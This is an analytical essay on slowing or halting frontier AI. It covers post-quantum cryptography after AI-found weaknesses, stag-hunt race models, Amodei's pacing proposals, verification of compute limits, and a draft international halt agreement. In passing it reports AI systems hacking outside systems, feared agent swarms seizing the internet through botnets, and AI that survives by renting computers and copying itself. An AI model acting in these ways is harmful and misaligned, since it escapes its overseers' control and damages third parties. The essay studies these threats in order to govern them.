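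The defence was available only because people had prepared it for a different danger, quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, began its search for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Without that earlier work, defenders would have been starting an eight-year search in 2026, with perhaps a year to complete it.

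Some equipment cannot switch in time anyway. The NSA (2026) warned that the algorithms some devices use to verify their own software may be difficult to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. It also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule for quantum computers applies equally well to AI. If data must stay secret for *x* years and the switch takes *y* years, the data is safe only if

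*x* + *y* < *z*,

where *z* is the time until an adversary can break the old encryption. A medical record that must stay private for ten years is at risk if *z* is less than ten years, even if the hospital switches tomorrow. No migration, however fast, can protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

Secrecy may also fail. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third with a comparable model could presumably do the same. The companies have similar models and test them for similar things, so the two discoveries are not entirely independent evidence. But they still suggest a much shorter head start than the four years between GCHQ's secret discovery of the RSA method and its public rediscovery. Rivals also learned from the announcement that there was something to find, though it helped them less than a rough description of a software bug would, because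 it did not identify which algorithm to attack.

If the companies had kept the discovery secret as well as the method, they would have avoided giving that clue, but few organisations would then have hurried. Whitehouse said some people had been treating the deadlines as optional. The companies revealed the danger and the remedy but not the method, which seems the right compromise if the remedy is sound. Outsiders cannot check the mathematics themselves, so they have to trust the companies and the governments that checked the findings.

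The replacement algorithms are also fairly new. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's advice surprised him for this reason. Cryptographers come to trust an algorithm after it survives years of attempts to break it, and the replacements have had fewer years of testing than today's encryption. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards. The attack is unrelated to the December discoveries, but it could mean that users who switch now have to switch again.

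Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. That ability reduces *D* for the next weakness, even if nobody has forecast it. It costs little to design into new equipment but is expensive to add to old equipment.

### What defenders gain from frontier progress

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, but it may still be right.

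Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. No system in use was affected, but the same attack five years later might have forced another expensive migration. Other people can easily confirm an attack like this by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that subtler improvements are harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert may still have to check that it proves the right statement.

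Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on. Preparing by adopting post-quantum algorithms would not help if those algorithms failed too. Secret-key encryption might survive even if public-key encryption did not, but people would then have to share keys in advance, perhaps by courier, and much of online commerce would need redesigning.

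If frontier development halted, defenders could keep using existing Mythos-class models to search their code, and maintainers would have time to work through the thousands of reports they already have. But defenders would lose the chance to find deeper flaws before someone else does, and they would go without better tools that might write and test the repairs.

How much that loss matters depends on who else stops. If every developer stopped, attackers would not get stronger models either, and a weakness that only a stronger model could find would probably stay hidden for longer. The weaknesses announced in December had always existed, and nobody is known to have exploited them before AI found them. But a human mathematician or a government that secretly broke the agreement could still find such a weakness. If only the American companies stopped, defenders could lose their advance warning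 while foreign developers continued the search.

In biology, a halt in frontier AI development would set defenders back less. The slow parts of their work are trials, factories, stockpiles and international rules, and governments could make progress on all of them with the AI they already have. A stronger model might find a broad-spectrum antiviral sooner, which could save many lives, but it might also help someone design a pathogen that the drug does not stop.

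## Whether the frontier can be slowed or steered

Defenders would also have more time if frontier developers took longer to reach a dangerous capability. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei proposed laws to do so.

### Slowing, pausing, halting and steering

Pacing means slowing the rate of frontier progress without stopping it. A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models, and a halt is a stop with no set end. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing more precisely as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition suits the question of dissemination because it concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, which pacing delays but does not prevent.

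Steering means changing what developers build or what they use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move chips from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In its example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. This would slow the frontier as well as steer it. Other proposals would change the design of the AI. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own and not act in the world.

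A design that is safer in one way may be no safer in another. A Scientist AI might be much less likely to escape human control, but its correct answer to a question about viruses could still help a terrorist. A model that never learned dangerous biology would be less useful to that terrorist, but it might be no less likely to escape control.

Only a halt below the dangerous level would make the argument's second premise false, because frontier developers would then never reach that level. The other two kinds of slowing, pacing and pausing, would only delay their reaching it.

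### Technologies that people have held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the common assumption that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Her examples of restraint include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills around half a million people a year. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year.

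Grace's best example is probably genetically modifying people. It could make a country more competitive, and no worldwide treaty forbids it, yet hardly anyone pursues it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

These cases show that restraint is possible, but most were easier than AI. Genetically modified children would take twenty years to benefit a country's economy, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks. Restraint has also been less reliable where a technology offered a military advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Asilomar is the closest case to pacing, because the scientists stopped briefly and then carried on more carefully. However, they were not competing for customers.

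Slowing AI would at least be popular in the United States. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer josefely, cites an early October poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

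### Why the race may be a stag hunt

In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building more weapons, whatever the other side does. Grace doubted that AI fits this pattern, because nobody gains by being first to build something that destroys them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point in a 2026 essay about the risk of losing control of AI.

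Carlsmith imagines two countries, yours and a rival, that could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance that your country leads the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the value of the resulting world is somewhere between that of a world your country leads and one the rival leads.

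If the rival will rush, you have good reason to rush too, since your winning would be safer and better for you. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and leading the world may not be worth that risk.

Whether it is worth it depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose you value a world your country leads at 100, one the rival leads at 50, the result of mutual restraint at 75 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to win if both rush. Combined with Carlsmith's probabilities, these invented values give the following expected values.

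| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

Neither country gains by changing course alone, whether both are going slowly or both are rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better by rushing, whatever the other did.

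Your best choice in a stag hunt depends on how much you trust the other side. With these values, going slowly is better if you think there is at least a 46% chance the rival will too. If a world led by the rival is worth only 20 to you, and mutual restraint is still halfway between the two outcomes, you need to be at least 84% sure. If that world is worth less than about 11, rushing is better even when you are certain the rival will go slowly.

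Whether this is a stag hunt also depends on how dangerous the governments think the technology is. Suppose both put the three chances of extinction at 5%, 6% and 1%, and keep the original values. Mutual restraint is now worth 74 and a race 71, so both would gain slightly from an agreement they could enforce. But either could get 95 by rushing while the other waited, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith accepts that a government that does not believe in the danger may rush whatever others do. The stag hunt therefore offers hope mainly if both governments think the danger is large.

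Mutual restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did would be only 35%. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, partly because a national law can bind every company in a country, while no equivalent authority can bind countries.

A cautious developer can also act alone. If it is ahead, it can spend its lead time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until its competitors catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and fall behind, but the other developers would keep racing.

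### What people proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. It later had 1,171 signatures, up from the 1,134 reported by Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Carlsmith supports the same approach, which he calls "building the brakes", because a society may not know it needs to slow down until there is little time left to work out how.

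Amodei went further in September. His reasons were the recent acceleration in AI research and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that researchers now need to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

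His plan had three steps. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

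Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It does not limit what either country builds, but regular discussion of incidents may make it easier for the two governments to negotiate limits later.

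On 29 September President Trump and the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including evaluators from outside the company and supervision by an independent board. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court. The companies promised to build more carefully but did not agree to slow down, and on the same day Trump repeated his support for the rapid expansion of data centres. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

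His second essay, at the end of November, proposed that AI legislation should have at least five elements.

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
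4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The frontier advances at a controlled pace. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government would have the power to block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. The fourth element is a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Amodei still rejects a pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

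### How much time the proposals would gain

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

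Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects delays of about two and four weeks if Anthropic continues it throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic also postponed a pre-training run by six weeks but carried on with its other research. In the model, that postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. A company that postpones one training run can use the time to improve its methods for the next.

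Cutting the computing power available for research would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself. All of these estimates come from people who want a much longer slowdown, and the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can automate research. Even so, the difference between days and a year suggests that slowing research gains far more time than a gap between training runs.

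### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Leavy makes it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Amodei accepts part of it. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argued in the September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On the public evidence, that lead is four to eight months, plus any further lead from work the American companies have not released.

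Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require slowing AI for many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than its lead in time. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments, so this advantage matters more as AI takes over research. A country can recover from losing a few months if it can work much faster afterwards.

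As a rough calculation, suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If American companies limited capabilities research to 15% of their computing power, that research would use 1.35 units. If China used 64%, the share in Larsen and Dean's example before any cuts, its research would use 0.64 units, less than half as much. But American companies compete with each other, and five of equal size would have only 0.27 units each for this research. If China combined all its research in one project, that project would have more than twice as much as any of them. Parrack also discusses this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

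Bauschard questions what it would mean for China to lead, since one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and has better robots. A slightly better model does not by itself produce drones. He also warns that if China thought the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before that happened. Racing ahead therefore has strategic dangers, though a country that fell far behind would risk its security in a different way.

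### Money and who writes the rules

Commercial pressure discourages any company from slowing down alone. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down. Basu describes a share prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

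Amodei defends Anthropic's position at the frontier as a way to draw other companies into a "race to the top" on safety, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because even the industry's best safety practices are far from good enough.

Companies would find it easier to slow down together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's help.

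Government involvement raises the problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf thinks Amodei consistently seeks regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and regulators can impose large fines, but an AI company's evaluators might depend on the same funders as the company. If they earned much less than the company's staff, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

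In his November essay, published after Karpf's article, Amodei addresses part of this by proposing to make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. But Karpf's questions about who chooses and pays the evaluators remain unanswered, and the White House accord lacks the legal force that Karpf thinks makes supervision work. According to Basu, on the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

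### Checking that everyone is going slowly

An agreement in a stag hunt works only if each side can be confident enough that the other is keeping to it. Inspectors might find pacing harder to check than a halt. If a halt requires all the chips in a data centre to be switched off, the centre's electricity use reveals a violation. Pacing may let the chips serve customers and run safety experiments, so they use about the same amount of power whether or not their owner is cheating.

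One way to tell the difference is to check the calculations. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are working on. A developer would later have to show inspectors a training run that produces those snapshots, and the inspectors could repeat short sections to check whether the results match. This would make it hard to disguise a forbidden training run, but a developer could still use chips that the inspectors did not know about. Separating permitted research from forbidden research would also require judgement, because a method that makes models easier to control may make them more useful too.

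Larsen and Dean's audited disclosures are a simpler start and could work inside the United States fairly soon. An auditor with access to a company's records can see which teams are using which chips, and employees can report false figures. Neither safeguard would be as dependable in a foreign country whose government wanted to cheat. In the earlier example, though, restraint was worthwhile for a government if there was at least a 46% chance that its rival was also going slowly, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

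### What slowing does to those behind

Suppose that without a slowdown, frontier developers would reach a dangerous capability in month 0 and followers would match it in month 6. Now suppose a slowdown delays the frontier developers until month 6. The effect on followers depends on how they make progress. If they advance independently, they still get there in month 6, so the capability spreads no later and the frontier developers lose their lead. If they depend wholly on copying the frontier, they get there in month 12. If the slowdown delays them by three months, they get there in month 9 and the lead is three months.

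The adaptation buffer also depends on when defenders learn of the danger. The last two columns compare a case where the danger is forecast in month −12, a year before the original date, with one where nobody notices it until the frontier gets there. All of these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| How followers advance | Frontier gets there | Followers get there | Lead | Buffer with a forecast | Buffer without one |
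|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Independently | Month 6 | Month 6 | none | 18 months | none |
| Partly by copying | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| Wholly by copying | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | 24 months | 6 months |

Slowing the frontier can shorten or eliminate the buffer if nobody has forecast the danger, because defenders lose the advance warning they get when the frontier reaches a dangerous capability first. It never shortens the buffer if somebody has already forecast the danger, so slowing down is much safer alongside good forecasting.

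More generally, let *L* be the original lead, *d* the frontier's delay and φ the share of that delay that passes to followers. Dissemination then comes φ*d* later, and the remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − φ)*d*.

The leader can slow down by *L*/(1 − φ) before it loses its lead, where *L* is the length of the lead and φ is the share of the delay that passes to followers. With a six-month lead, it can slow down by six months if followers are independent, or by a year if half of the delay passes to them. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead is therefore too strict unless followers get nothing from the frontier.

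None of this applies to capabilities that frontier models already have. Followers can copy or rediscover those regardless of what the leaders do next, so slowing the frontier in 2027 would do little to delay the spread of the capabilities Mythos Preview had in 2026.

### How far followers depend on the frontier

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal, but they don't estimate the size of the effect. The history of reasoning models supports them to some extent. After Meta's best open-weight model drew level with the closed ones in the summer of 2024, OpenAI moved ahead with its reasoning models, and DeepSeek followed. Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits, a skill that closed models mostly refuse to demonstrate, which may be further evidence that followers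 copy closed models.

Other evidence suggests that followers depend less on the frontier. DeepSeek's engineers worked out for themselves how to train V3 cheaply on restricted chips, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than every other model, open or closed, on a test of improving other models through post-training. Followers' chips also get better whether or not the frontier advances. Sometimes a follower needs only to know that something is possible, as the quick rediscoveries of software flaws in 2026 showed.

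Partial dependence therefore seems most likely, but nobody has measured φ. A direct measurement would require the frontier to slow down while followers tried to continue. The summer of 2024 came closest to such a test, but it was short and involved few models.

The share may also rise if a slowdown lasts. In the two-country model described earlier, the leader gained 2 points a month, while the follower gained 1 through its own research and also absorbed a fifth of the gap each month. If the leader slows to 1.5 points a month, it reaches a capability 12 points above its present level two months late, and the follower reaches it about 1.4 months late. For a capability 60 points above that level, the leader is ten months late and the follower about nine. As the gap shrinks, the follower absorbs less, so it eventually slows to the leader's pace, and the lead settles at about 1.7 months, down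 from 2.5. But if the leader slowed to less than the follower's own 1 point a month, the follower would overtake it. These speeds are invented too, but they suggest that a moderate, lasting slowdown reduces the lead less than stopping completely, which would let the same follower catch up in three and a half months.

Dangerous capabilities would spread even later if followers also agreed to slow down. If the United States and China both delayed a capability by six months, everyone would reach it six months later and the leader would keep its lead, even if neither country copied from the other. This would hold only as long as no capable developer outside the agreement published its weights.

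The details of a pacing rule could also affect how quickly capabilities spread. Amodei's waiting period limits the use of a new model to build its successors. If a company could sell the model during those 60 to 90 days, a foreign developer could distil from it, or use it for research that the company was not yet allowed to do. The rule would then slow the leader more than its followers. Larsen and Dean's plan has a milder version of this problem, because chips moved from research to customers would produce more answers for followers to copy. To delay the spread of capabilities as well, a waiting period would have to cover public release, which would cost companies more and give them a stronger reason to oppose it.

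## What follows for a pause or a halt

Barnett concludes that if a dangerous capability will spread once any developer has it, the surest way to avoid the harm is to stop before anyone develops it. Toner and Amodei accept much of this argument, but Toner would use the available time to build defences, and Amodei would slow frontier development.

Even if dangerous capabilities do spread, a halt is justified only if three other conditions hold. It has to be easier to enforce than nonproliferation, because otherwise falling costs and leaky barriers will defeat both. Frontier AI also has to still be below the dangerous level, and the harm avoided has to outweigh what people lose by going without better AI.

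### Why Barnett would stop before training

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help build another model that would. A model also counts if someone could modify it to do either. This makes the definition strict for open-weight models, since a model that passes its developer's tests may become dangerous after someone else retrains it.

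Until a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training, and people can go on using the AI they already have. Once one exists, governments have to control inference as well. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to find every cluster big enough to run the dangerous model, and such a cluster might be only a couple of servers.

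The developer could offer to delete the model, but a rival government could not check that every copy was gone. Even a tamper-proof log of the copies made during training would not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes recover data from a chip by measuring side effects such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than any thief, because it has the chips in its own building. Somebody may also have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. A cautious rival would therefore assume that a copy survived, and might want a similar model of its own.

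Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Losing track of existing chips | Tampering with chip monitoring |
| New kinds of AI that need less training compute | Losing track of new chip production | AI companies' political influence |
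| Training a dangerous model | Better distributed training | States' refusal of inspections |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Failure of research restrictions | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Releasing AI that can survive on its own | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Geopolitical change | |

Everything in the left-hand column is information that people or machines can copy. The extreme case is AI that can survive on its own by renting computers and copying itself between them. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered stopping such an AI by shutting down the global internet or damaging electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even those measures would be enough.

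Nobody can tell in advance when a government is about to pass a point of no return, so Barnett recommends preparing early. This reasoning doesn't establish when to halt, and someone could have used it to demand a halt in 2020, when stopping would have sacrificed a great deal and prevented little. The reasoning supports early preparation more strongly than an early halt.

### The limits in a draft agreement

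Aaron Scher, Barnett and two colleagues worked out what a halt would require in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
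| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
| Other training with more than 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s | Legal only in a declared, monitored facility |

The main limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and his co-authors set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, leaving some room for algorithms to improve.

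Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster rule would affect few individuals. Running continuously at half its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the rule would make a secret violation slow. The rule also limits memory to 1.28 terabytes, which is slightly too little to hold Kimi K3's compressed weights but easily enough for smaller models.

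The United States and China would run the agreement together. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities, and inspectors from both powers would have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But both powers would have to consent to each of these inspections, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on spies, satellites and whistleblowers to make up for this, and allows sanctions and eventually force against a country that keeps violating the agreement.

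The halt could last for decades. The proposal is to end it once safety researchers have a record of success lasting years and governments have strong controls on misuse and proliferation. If proliferation cannot be prevented, governments could never meet the second condition, and the halt could end safely only if people used it to build defences that work when everyone has the capability.

### How long the limits would hold

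Better algorithms gradually make any fixed compute threshold less strict. Suppose the largest unmonitored cluster falls short of training a dangerous model by a factor *M*, and the compute needed for that model falls by a factor *g* each year. The cluster becomes sufficient after

*t* = ln *M* / ln *g*

years. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If a dangerous model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, *M* would be 100.

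| Yearly fall in compute needed | *M* = 10 | *M* = 100 | *M* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The rate of progress matters more than the starting margin. When progress is 10-fold a year, a margin ten times larger adds one year, while slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds more than nine years in the middle column. Faster chips do not make the limit less effective in the same way, because the limit is on computing power, not the number of chips. But they make it cheaper to assemble many permitted clusters and train across all of them.

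Governments could keep lowering the limit, but at 3-fold yearly progress, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. According to the draft, finding clusters may already become quite difficult below 100 chips. A single invention could also use up much of the margin without warning. By one estimate cited in the draft, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A reduction of that size would cut a margin of 100 to 14 and take 1.8 years off the 4.2 years it would otherwise last.

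In the long run, falling costs might defeat a halt just as they defeat nonproliferation. But nobody can steal, download or distil from a dangerous model that does not exist, so a secret developer would have to work out for itself how to make one. The 60-fold estimate comes from a period when followers could learn from stronger models. During a halt they could still learn from existing models, but this would mostly bring them up to those models' level.

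Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a rogue developer trying to match a halted frontier. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, unless AI speeds up the research. A halt is therefore also a delay, but probably one of years, compared with the recent lag of four to eight months after a capability appears.

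### Enforcing a ban on research

Most of that difference depends on slowing algorithmic progress. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on distributed training and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations that might be hiding something. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it, and to a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet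 weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying all 5,000 staff a million dollars a year to do something else would cost $5 billion a year, which is little compared with what the companies spend on chips, though some researchers could earn more by cheating.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. A physicist with a new bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium to test it, but an AI researcher can test many ideas on a cluster that the draft permits. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections, and Barnett adds that governments may not let inspectors see their classified programmes.

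Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce a research ban at home. He doubts that either the United States or China could be confident that the other had no secret programme. The two countries might stop building data centres but still race each other on algorithms, because each expected the other to do so. The surveillance needed to rule this out also frightens him. He concludes that limits on chips could hold for at least a few years, and possibly much longer, but that uncontrolled research may make a pause of several decades impossible.

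The 2025 draft lets people keep using existing models, on the grounds that the models of August 2025 could not do enough AI research for their use to matter. That is harder to assume of current models, now that AI writes most of the code at the big developers. A halt beginning at the end of 2026 would probably have to include some monitoring of what large data centres use their models for, which is the kind of control an early halt was supposed to make unnecessary.

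A research ban could be worth having even if some researchers broke it, because those who cannot publish, recruit openly or run large experiments will make slower progress. If the ban only slowed progress from 10-fold to 3-fold a year, it would more than double the time before an unmonitored cluster became dangerous.

### Stockpiled chips and sudden jumps

Another objection is that a pause creates an overhang. Chips and ideas pile up while training is illegal, and developers use them all at once when the pause ends.

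Suppose governments ban large training runs for one year but let companies keep buying chips and doing research. The growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues used give a rough idea of the size of the jump that would follow. Hardware improves 1.36-fold a year, algorithms improve 2.8-fold, and the leader's spending grows 3-fold, so an ordinary year multiplies effective compute by about 11.4.

| What stops for a year | Jump when the pause ends | Lasting delay |
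|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 11.4-fold | Little more than the length of a training run |
| Training runs and research | 4.1-fold | About 5 months |
| Training runs, research and growth in computing power | None | 12 months |

A jump in capabilities is bad for defenders because they miss the intermediate models, from which they could have learned what was coming. If followers have used the pause to catch up, several developers may also jump at about the same time, leaving defenders little or no lag between the leader and the followers in which to prepare.

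This is a good objection to a short pause with a known end date, but a weaker one to a halt, because investors would have little reason to fill data centres with chips that nobody could use for training. The draft would also let the two powers cap the yearly production of AI chips. Carlsmith would have governments approve one stage of development at a time, which would spread the jump over several steps.

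If a country abandoned the agreement, it could use existing chips to start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend the wait to a decade or more. They would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and rely on monitoring to catch a violation in time. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might hide a stockpile of chips before the ban began, so a long public negotiation could add to the overhang.

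### Who would hold the power

Whoever enforces a halt could abuse that power. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Under the draft agreement, two governments would decide who could train AI and which methods were legal, and one of them is already authoritarian.

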